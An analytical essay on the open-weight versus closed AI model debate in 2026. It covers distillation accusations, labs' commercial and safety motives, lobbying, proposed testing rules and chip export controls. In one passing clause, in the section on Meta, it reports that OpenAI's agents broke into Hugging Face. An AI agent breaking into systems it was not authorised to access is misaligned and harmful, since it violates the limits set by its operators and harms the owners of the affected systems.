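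The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3. Within a week of its launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 with large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers were sceptical. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

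The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Because of the export-control order in June, an ordinary customer could have used Fable for only about 19 days before Moonshot launched K3. That is long enough to collect many answers and use them in the last stages of training, which can change a model's skills a lot, as GLM-5.3 showed. But it is much too short for Fable's answers to account for the basic training of a model as large as K3. A lab can also both innovate and distill, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

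Anthropic's customer account records could provide better evidence about the alleged copying than any comparison of the two models, because copying on this scale should leave a pattern of systematic questions. Until someone publishes such evidence, the accusation about Fable remains unproven.

Closed labs can try to stop distillation by banning the accounts involved, but those accounts belong to paying customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out at roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so distillation's share could be small.

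### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares in the United States has to tell buyers what could go wrong, and can be sued if it leaves out something important. Anthropic therefore had a reason to admit in the October filing that competitors could hurt it, which makes the filing useful evidence about Claim B.

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic tells investors in its filing's passage on distillation that others have tried to copy its models, including by sending them systematic questions, and may continue. It says this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch similar ones at lower cost. Copies might also lack its safety controls, and copying could raise national security concerns. Anthropic also warns in the filing that strict rules in the United States and other Western countries could let companies elsewhere develop and sell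 AI faster.

The commercial and safety worries thus appear in the same document. The passage supports the second step of Claim B, that followers who copy a leading model can reduce the value of the lead. But it is mainly about distillation, which a closed competitor can also do. And lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the passage shows that Anthropic recognises the danger, but not how large the company thinks it is.

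Anthropic conceded something similar in its public statement in July, when it agreed with the industry's letter that open weights "strengthen competition at least for some use cases".

Investors were hearing customers' complaints about price well before the filing. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the consumer-technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

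Anthropic's results are much better than "existential" suggests. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, while open-weight models were taking over most of the traffic on Vercel's gateway. Growth had been 144% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's own models, several of which users disliked, and on a strong release from OpenAI. He also mentions Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, and claims that people use less AI in the summer.

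Open models may still have cost Anthropic a lot of money, since its revenue might have grown even faster without them. But the figures show that open models have not yet destroyed the value of being ahead. They mostly threaten the labs' future income, and the labs have signed contracts that depend on that income. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was only 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure, so it has limited room to lower prices unless its costs fall too.

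### Why other companies gain when weights are free

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Model weights are useless without chips, electricity and software, so the companies that sell those things gain when the weights are free.

Suppose a business pays $100 a month for a closed model, of which $40 covers computing and the rest goes to the developer's research and profit. If the business switches to an open model and its bill falls to $50, nearly all of it for computing, the suppliers of computing earn more even though the customer pays half as much.

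This gives chip sellers such as Nvidia an obvious reason to support open weights. They may also prefer selling to hosts of open models, which are more numerous and mostly smaller than the largest closed labs, and so have less power to bargain over prices or develop replacement chips. Those labs are big enough to look for alternatives. Google trains and runs its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic leases Google's chips and has a small team designing custom ones.

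Hosting companies gain because they can sell a leading model without paying to train it. Eastwood reports Nagle's comparison with Red Hat, which built its business on supporting the free operating system Linux. Red Hat's customers paid it to take responsibility when something went wrong.

Open weights make application companies less dependent on suppliers that may become competitors. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It can adapt that model to its product and control what each request costs, and it no longer has to send all its customers' work to Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with it. Companies can also switch to another closed lab, as Spellbook did when it faced a similar conflict.

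It is less obvious why a developer would pay to train a model and then give it away. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, study this with a two-stage model. Developers first choose how open to make their models, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. The people who build applications then choose which model to use, and the share who pick model *j* is

share = e^(D_j) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(D) over all models)

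Here D measures how attractive a model is, given its quality, openness and price, and the 1 stands for the option of using no model. A more open model may attract more application builders. Its developer uses what it learns from their work to improve the next version, which attracts more builders.

Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost. They conclude that companies publish weights mainly for long-run benefits. This is plausible, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta released Llama to gain market share and build an ecosystem around it. But Jamison and Yu infer the long-run value from the companies' choices, assuming those choices were sensible. If some companies overestimated the benefits, the estimate would look much the same.

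Followers have the most to gain from publishing their weights. A company with the eighth-best closed model would sell very little of it, so publishing the weights gives up little income, and the model may become the standard that other people build tools for. Publishing also lowers the prices that the leaders can charge. The leaders would give up much more income by publishing their own models. Jamison and Yu cite the economist Habibi, who found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier.

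Meta's releases this October fit that pattern. Patience reports that Meta launched Muse Wonder, its first model to compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. If Habibi is right, publishing their best models will also become less attractive to Moonshot and Z.ai as they get closer to the lead.

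## Do labs' releases and lobbying fit a commercial motive or a safety motive?

A leading lab has the most income to lose by publishing its weights, and its models are the most likely to be dangerous. Keeping its best model closed therefore makes sense whether it wants to protect its profits or prevent misuse. Some of its other decisions are better evidence of its motive, because commercial and safety motives would lead to different choices.

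### What each motive predicts

| | Mainly commercial motive | Mainly safety motive |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the lab publishes | Models it couldn't sell for much | Models that add little risk according to tests |
| When it publishes | When free rivals have taken that part of the market, or when it has something better to sell | When testing is finished, or when equally capable models are already public |
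| What it does with old models | Keeps them closed if their design could help rivals | Has no objection to publishing them once they are harmless |
| Which rules it backs | Rules that cost its rivals more than itself | Rules that also bind its own models, even at a cost |
| When its position changes | When its customers or competitors change | When models' abilities or the evidence of harm change |

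The timing of a release rarely shows whether a lab's motive was commercial or safety-related. Once a competitor has published a strong model, a lab that publishes a similar one gives up less income and adds less risk, because customers and attackers already have a free alternative.

A simple ratio shows how much an observation should change anyone's mind:

strength of evidence = chance of the observation under a commercial motive ÷ chance of it under a safety motive

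A lab's decision to keep its best model closed is weak evidence of its motive if profit-seeking and safety-minded labs are about equally likely to make that decision. If the chances were 95% for a profit-seeking lab and 90% for a safety-minded one, the ratio would be 1.06, and the decision would barely favor the commercial motive. If they were 90% and 30%, the ratio would be 3, and someone who started with even odds should then think the commercial motive three times as likely as the safety motive. Nobody can measure these chances, but a rough guess is often enough to tell whether an observation is useful. Most labs probably have both motives, so the best evidence comes from cases where safety and profit favor different choices.

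### OpenAI, from the 2016 email to gpt-oss

Within weeks of launching OpenAI as a nonprofit, its founders were discussing how to become less open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe system. He also wrote that sharing everything in the meantime made sense because it helped with recruitment.

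Sutskever wrote this in a private email when OpenAI had no product to protect, so it is better evidence of a sincere safety concern than a public statement would be. It is also evidence that OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to attract staff. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it released this one in March 2024 to defend itself after Musk sued.

By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". That month Sutskever told an interviewer that competition was the more important reason at the time. Details of hardware and training would do little to help a criminal misuse GPT-4, but they would help a rival lab build its own version. They could also speed up a race to build more dangerous systems, which is closer to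 what Sutskever had feared in 2016.

OpenAI's public attitude to openness changed after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Days later, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it wasn't the top priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, notes that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5, one of those stronger closed models, two days after gpt-oss.

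The release fits both motives. OpenAI released a model that wouldn't compete much with GPT-5, and tests had found that it added little risk. The worst-case study is slightly better evidence for the safety motive, because a company that only wanted developers' goodwill could have skipped trying to make its own model dangerous. Altman's change of mind is better evidence for the commercial motive, because he talked about strategy and history rather than new evidence on risk, even though R1 had reduced the marginal risk of publishing a similar model.

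### Meta's changes of direction

When Meta was publishing its best models, Mark Zuckerberg openly discussed the commercial side of openness. Meta makes its money from advertising, and in 2024 he said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). He also argued that openness would stop a few companies from holding all the power, and acknowledged that a big jump in ability might one day make a model unsafe to publish.

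In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) describes this as a break with the Llama tradition. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the risks acceptable for release in the company's own assistant, Meta AI, partly because of the safeguards around the model. People who download a model can leave out such safeguards, so Meta had a coherent safety reason to keep this one closed.

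Four months later Meta changed direction again. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg was now "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others were discussing, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In the same article, he warned against any policy that would slow American releases "even by a month".

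If danger had been Meta's main reason for closing Muse Spark, it would naturally have become more cautious, since models had become more capable since April and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Instead, it launched new open-weight models. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Safety reasoning could also explain the release, because Kimi K3's weights were already public and another strong open model would add less risk. But Zuckerberg's stated reasons were mainly about concentrated power and competition with China.

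When Zuckerberg made the promise, Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market. Meta released the weights on 15 October, three days after releasing a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. OpenAI had also released its open model within days of a better closed one. Meta's wait also left time for extra safety training, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta added because open weights raise considerations of their own. Meta also says the model met the thresholds in its safety framework.

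Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's lab, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. The model's licence is better evidence of motive than his explanation. It includes "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, but evidently not all, can use the model for free. Charging large users does nothing to prevent misuse, so a safety motive wouldn't explain it.

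Kitson also connects the release to the EU's exemptions for open-source models. The exemptions may have been a reason to publish Glimmer, which has a permissive licence. They are a less likely reason for Muse Spark Open, because its commercial terms, like Kimi K3's, probably disqualify it.

Meta's record fits the commercial motive better than OpenAI's does. Meta released the weights of its best models when it wasn't selling access to them, kept its new model closed when it hoped to catch the leading labs, and began releasing weights again when Chinese developers were winning over the people who build on open models. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. If the board blocks a release that Meta wants, that will be much better evidence of a safety motive than further written statements.

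### Anthropic's closed models

Anthropic had never released an open-weight model as of July 2026, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Dario Amodei was warning about the release of weights before Anthropic existed. He signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing, which suggests that the warning was not invented to protect Claude. Even if the belief is sincere, it has become more convenient now that it protects a very large business.

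Anthropic has also given up sales for the sake of caution. In April it offered Mythos Preview, a model customers would certainly have paid for, only to selected defenders. A purely commercial lab might briefly restrict a model to attract publicity or because it lacked chips, but it would usually sell it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results is similar evidence. Both decisions suggest that safety affects what these labs do with their best models. They are weaker evidence about open weights, because the models would have been closed anyway.

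Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding old models. Anyone can now download models much more capable than the Claude models of 2023, so releasing the weights of those older models would give attackers almost nothing. In Anthropic's July reply, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". By that standard, Anthropic could provide a public good and lose little by releasing its 2023 models, but it apparently hasn't released them.

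Anthropic may have other reasons to keep its old models closed. Their weights would reveal how it designs models, which could help Chinese labs as well as American competitors, and Amodei considers Chinese labs' progress a safety problem. Attackers might also practise on an old Claude to find ways around a new one's safeguards. And a company doesn't have to give away everything that is harmless. Still, a lab with a commercial motive would almost certainly keep harmless models closed, while a lab with a safety motive would be only fairly likely to, so keeping them closed somewhat supports the critics.

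### Chinese labs that keep models closed

Some Chinese companies also withhold the weights of their best models. In 2025 Alibaba offered its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service while publishing smaller ones. ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao has a huge audience, did much the same. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which had far fewer customers to lose, published their best models. This division fits the commercial predictions well. Differences in danger don't obviously explain it, since DeepSeek's open models were about as capable as Alibaba's closed ones.

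Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the main exception, because the company gave safety as its reason and kept developers waiting. But it had already launched the model as a service, so it could earn money from GLM-5.3 during the delay.

If more Chinese models stay closed, that may not reflect the labs' motives. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), a July news report, mentions meetings at which Chinese authorities and leading technology companies discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

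 a news report from July, mentions meetings at which Chinese authorities and leading technology companies discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### July 2026, day by day

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July, and American officials soon discussed restricting Chinese models. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The article's evidence was weaker than its headline and consisted of arguments Amodei had already made publicly, OpenAI's public warnings about distillation, and comments from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but OpenAI had not explained how it would treat open ones.

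The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but did not directly oppose a ban. On 24 July, 25 organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted it in his first post on X. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

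OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the weekend. As of 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was still not among them. Amodei published his reply on the night of 27 July, after three days of criticism.

OpenAI and Google's absence from the letter became a news story that weekend, but neither company learned anything new about the dangers of open weights. A safety motive therefore doesn't explain when they signed, though both may have agreed with the letter all along. Signing was also easy, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

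The simplest commercial explanation predicts that companies selling closed models will oppose open ones, so it does not easily explain their signatures either. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests another commercial reason for signing. OpenAI had recently been required to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and a ban on some models would make it more normal for officials to decide what any company may offer. This is plausible, but a commercial explanation that fits both signing and not signing is hard to disprove.

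### The letter and Amodei's reply

| Subject | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on strong models without training their own | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry among developers, clouds, chip makers and applications lowers costs | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers' control | Customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
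| Defence against attacks | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Thinks broad access may help attackers more |
| Safeguards | More people can find flaws and build protections | Thinks openness may make safeguards harder to develop |
| Reliance on a few closed models | Creates single points of failure | Does not respond |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted measures and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
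| Restrictions | Governments should avoid premature limits on open models | Opposes a ban but wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Each side partly argues against a position the other doesn't hold. The signatories spend much of the letter opposing a prohibition that Amodei doesn't want. Amodei objects to the claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the text that Nvidia published says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

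They disagree about when governments should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release. His main example is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus years before a defence was ready. If he is right, waiting for a demonstrated harm would be a terrible policy there, though it might be reasonable for a model that only makes familiar attacks on websites a little cheaper.

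The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models puts critical technology in the hands of a few providers, one of which is Anthropic. In his reply, Amodei accepts that open weights help competition, but he doesn't discuss whether that concentration is itself a safety risk, which is the question where his commercial conflict of interest is greatest.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has made the accusation most forcefully. The Next Web quotes his post about Anthropic: "They won't stop until they kneecap open source." On the All-In podcast, he objected to calling Chinese models tainted by theft. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that the label would scare American developers away from models they can legally download and build on, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Bill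 Gurley, who made the same charge in 2023, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy".

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm, made the fullest case for a commercial motive in a 2024 opinion article. The article responded to a new government board on AI safety, whose 22 members included no one from a start-up. The article, which a16z republished, claims that "the true purpose" of AI regulation is "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". It compares the safety warnings to Microsoft's attacks on Linux around 2000, when Steve Ballmer called the free operating system "a cancer". The firm invests in many companies that build on open models, so it gains if those models stay free.

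Microsoft's warnings about Linux are a useful comparison because Linux threatened Microsoft's main product at the time and the warnings turned out to be badly wrong. But Microsoft's commercial motive didn't make the warnings wrong, and a copy of Linux couldn't help anyone plan a biological attack.

a16z also anticipated that large companies might praise openness in public, confident that rules would take effect once an open model became a competitive threat. This would explain why Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed in 2026. It also makes the accusation very difficult to test, because support for open models now counts as evidence of capture just as opposition does.

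A rule based on a model's abilities is ambiguous in the same way. The skills that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in large programs, also make it worth buying. Even a rule written only for safety would therefore start to apply at about the point where an open model becomes a serious competitor, so the threshold alone can't show a lab's motive. A lab that wanted the rule to cover models much weaker than any known to be dangerous would be easier to accuse of a commercial motive.

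Capture also requires a government to adopt the rules the company wants, and that had not happened by July. In August the White House was reportedly planning to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary review, which is closer to what the letter's signatories wanted. If business influence shaped that decision, it came at least partly from companies that gain from open weights.

Amodei answers the accusation of a commercial motive by saying that a ban on Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He points out that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so barring such businesses from using the models would do little for security. This argument is good and goes against Anthropic's immediate interest. It would be stronger evidence of his motives if he had published it before the criticism began, although he says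 he has held the same views for years.

The Next Web finds Anthropic's position coherent but convenient. When the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company complained that the standard behind the order could halt new releases by every frontier lab. A month later it called for mandatory testing. The two positions can be reconciled, because Anthropic had objected to a sudden order about an ability that other models shared, and a testing law could set the same standard for every lab in advance. But a lab that keeps control of its model can comply with such a law more easily than one that publishes the weights.

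### The rules that Amodei supports

None of Amodei's three proposals would stop people from downloading, modifying or running a model that had passed its tests, so Masnick's headline goes too far in claiming that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. But each proposal could help Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes chips, distillation and testing as the "chokepoints" that determine how powerful open models can become.

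Amodei's case for chip controls is mainly about military power and repression. He fears that an authoritarian government could train the strongest models and give them only to its army and security services, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether those models are open. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support the controls, because they slow Moonshot and Z.ai. But they don't protect Claude from its strongest rivals, because they don't slow OpenAI or Google, which take business from Anthropic at the top of the market, or Meta, which publishes American open models.

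Action against distillation fits the commercial motive most closely. The White House says Moonshot copied Anthropic, so Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance. Amodei objects mainly to copying that an authoritarian state supports. If he objected just as strongly to an American competitor copying Claude on the same scale, protecting the product would look like the more important reason.

Mandatory testing would also cover Anthropic's own models, and Amodei would exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities, as we would expect if the motive were safety. A commercial motive could lead to the same proposal, since a company with billions in revenue can afford tests that a smaller rival might struggle to pay for.

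A dispute in Massachusetts is more informative. Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, required the results to be published, and let the state's attorney general seek penalties in court. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Both labs sell closed models to the same customers, so their business model doesn't easily explain the difference. Anthropic backed the version that would cost it more. It may have expected the tests to hurt smaller rivals even more, or to improve its reputation with cautious customers, but its support for regular outside tests and legal penalties is still one of the better signs that its safety concerns are real.

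Another such sign came on 28 July, when 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Slowing the frontier would hurt the leading labs first, although they would lose much less if an international agreement also slowed everyone behind them.

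### The same test for the signatories

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concludes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. The 25 original signatories fit this pattern. None depended mainly on selling a closed frontier model, and they included chip and computer makers, investors, software companies and developers of open models.

Nvidia gains when cheaper models increase demand for chips. If it supported openness on principle, it would also open its own products, but it keeps CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips, proprietary. It publishes models, which other companies sell, while protecting the products it makes money from. The letter calls for more computing power for start-ups and researchers but doesn't mention chip export controls, which Nvidia has long opposed and Amodei considers the most direct remedy.

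Microsoft earns money both by renting out computers that run open models and by selling access to OpenAI's closed ones. Its attitude to openness has changed with its business. It attacked Linux when Linux competed with Windows, and supports it now that customers pay Microsoft to run Linux on rented servers. Amazon and Google signed even though they own stakes in Anthropic, but both have large cloud businesses that host open models.

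Replit, which sells programming tools, needs models at a good price. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone would welcome. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes the head of a start-up lobby calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Both openly state a commercial interest that their customers share.

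In August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, but he also urged Washington to remove hurdles for American ones and complained that Chinese developers had an advantage in training data. Looser rules on data would make Meta's models cheaper to build. If companies that warn about open weights deserve suspicion for seeking rules that would help them, Meta deserves it too.

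Some people who defend open models have nothing to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can modify and study these models in ways that closed services don't allow. They too have a professional interest in open models, but it is much smaller than Nvidia's and easy to check against how they work.

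### What is known about private lobbying

Companies write public letters knowing that customers and critics will read them, so they may ask for different things in private. The evidence about these private requests is poor. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for export controls and for licences for frontier developers, but it describes no meeting or document. Altman proposed licences for the most capable models in public, before the US Senate in May 2023. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) says that both labs lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, which matches their public statements.

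None of these reports shows a lab privately asking officials for a ban that it rejects in public, but they don't rule it out either. American lobbying disclosures list the bills and subjects a company discussed with the government, but not which side it took. A draft amendment or an email to an official would be much better evidence, because it would contain the wording the company wanted when it didn't expect a public audience.

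## Who gains and who loses under the proposed rules

A rule that delays open-weight models gives defenders more time to prepare and lets the leading closed labs charge a premium for longer. In the earlier examples, hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable equipment, and a lab earns an extra $500 million for every month it stays ahead. If open-weight models lag by 5.5 months, the hospitals are exposed for 3.5 months. A rule that adds two months to the lag cuts that exposure to 1.5 months and earns the lab another $1 billion. These effects are the same whether the lab lobbied for the rule only to make money or because it sincerely feared attacks.

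The lab's profit and the public's safety don't have to rise by the same amount, though. If the hospitals waste the extra time, the lab profits and nobody is safer. The lab also earns its premium from all its customers, most of whom want nothing dangerous, so a rule that delays only dangerous models can protect people while adding less to the lab's profit than a broader rule would. The lab also gains less if the rule delays its own models.

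### A ban on Chinese models

In July, US officials floated a ban that would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios.

A ban would cause very little delay, because the weights are already on computers around the world and criminals would ignore it. Sanctions might slow the development of the next models by reducing the labs' income, but Moonshot and Z.ai could still sell to customers in China and most other countries.

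American start-ups would pay most of the cost. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. Vercel's August figures allow a rough estimate of what a ban would cost such customers. Four Chinese developers processed 56% of the gateway's tokens for 14% of the spending. If customers moved all of that work to closed models at the average closed price, every $100 they spend now would become

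$86 + $56 × (86 ÷ 44) ≈ $195

That is an upper limit, because many customers would choose a cheap closed model or an American open one, such as gpt-oss, and some would use less AI.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would help closed American labs and Meta, which publishes a competing open model. Lambert and Xu argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that it would strengthen Anthropic and OpenAI at home while pushing other countries towards Chinese models. The ban would be hard to define. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, so the government would have to decide whether an American product made from Chinese weights counts as Chinese.

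### Testing every capable model

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require developers to submit models above a threshold of computing power to outside testers. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed", according to Amodei, who is quoted in Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*.

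Testing would probably delay a release by a few weeks, since CAISI needed about a month to assess GLM-5.3. A failed test could delay a model for much longer, especially an open one. A closed lab whose model fails can add filters, so its delay could be only days. An open-weight developer has to make the weights themselves resist tampering, which nobody knows how to do reliably, so the same standard could delay its model by months.

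Frank warns that a licensing regime would in effect close all models. That overstates the effect of a test that lets weaker models through, but it could easily be true of models near the frontier. He would rather Congress strengthen biosecurity controls directly, because foreign open models would remain available whatever rules American developers faced. Such controls would work regardless of which model an attacker used, but they would do nothing about hacking.

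David Sacks mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei himself models the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Aviation shows that an industry can survive strict testing, but it is less reassuring about competition, because two companies build most of the world's large airliners.

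Testing could also fail if it doesn't reach the developers who matter most. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has the same interest in preventing them. If only American developers had to take the tests, Meta would have to wait for permission to release a model, but attackers could still use the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

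The threshold could also miss dangerous models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on an exploit-writing test without a new base model, so a computing-power threshold that exempted GLM-5.2 might have exempted GLM-5.3 too. A threshold based on measured ability would have caught the change, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the threshold applies. Giving every large model a short, cheap screening test, and fully assessing only those that do well on it, would deal with most of this problem.

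### Tiered and delayed release

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes stricter release conditions for more capable models. The weights of some models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

A simpler version is a fixed delay between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. A three-month delay would give defenders that long to use the hosted version before anyone could run a private copy. The developer might offset some of its losses by charging more while it is the only host. Other hosts would lose business, and a hospital that can't send records outside its own network would have to wait to use the model.

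Giving weights only to verified users works until one of them leaks a copy, which took about a week with Meta's first Llama. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given month. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.998ⁿ

where n is the number of organisations. With 50 of them it is about 10% a month, and with 500 it is about 63%. Verified access might therefore protect a dangerous model for a few months if very few organisations have it. It can't replace public release for start-ups and universities, because there are far too many of them.

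A voluntary delay can fail even without a leak. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can consider a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing. The cautious company then loses users, with almost no benefit to the public.

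### Chip controls and the November rule

Chip controls slow the training of new models, but until November 2026 they had a large gap. A Chinese lab that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, that renting out computing power did not count as exporting it.

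The rule of 19 November closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 16 bits, that gives

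12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

Training at 40% of this speed would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Training at 8 bits would take about half as long. A Chinese lab below the limit can still serve customers and fine-tune models, but would struggle to train a new frontier model in time to compete. It can't get round the limit by joining several smaller sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work.

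Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects that gap to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

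If Moonshot's forecast is right, its models will spend longer growing out of date. Suppose each new model is four months behind on the day of its release. Its average lag until the next one is

4 + 6 ÷ 2 = 7 months with releases every six months

4 + 12 ÷ 2 = 10 months with releases every twelve months

The rule would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. It would add less to the lag of open models as a whole, because another developer may publish a better one in the meantime. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months for Chinese models, which is close to this estimate.

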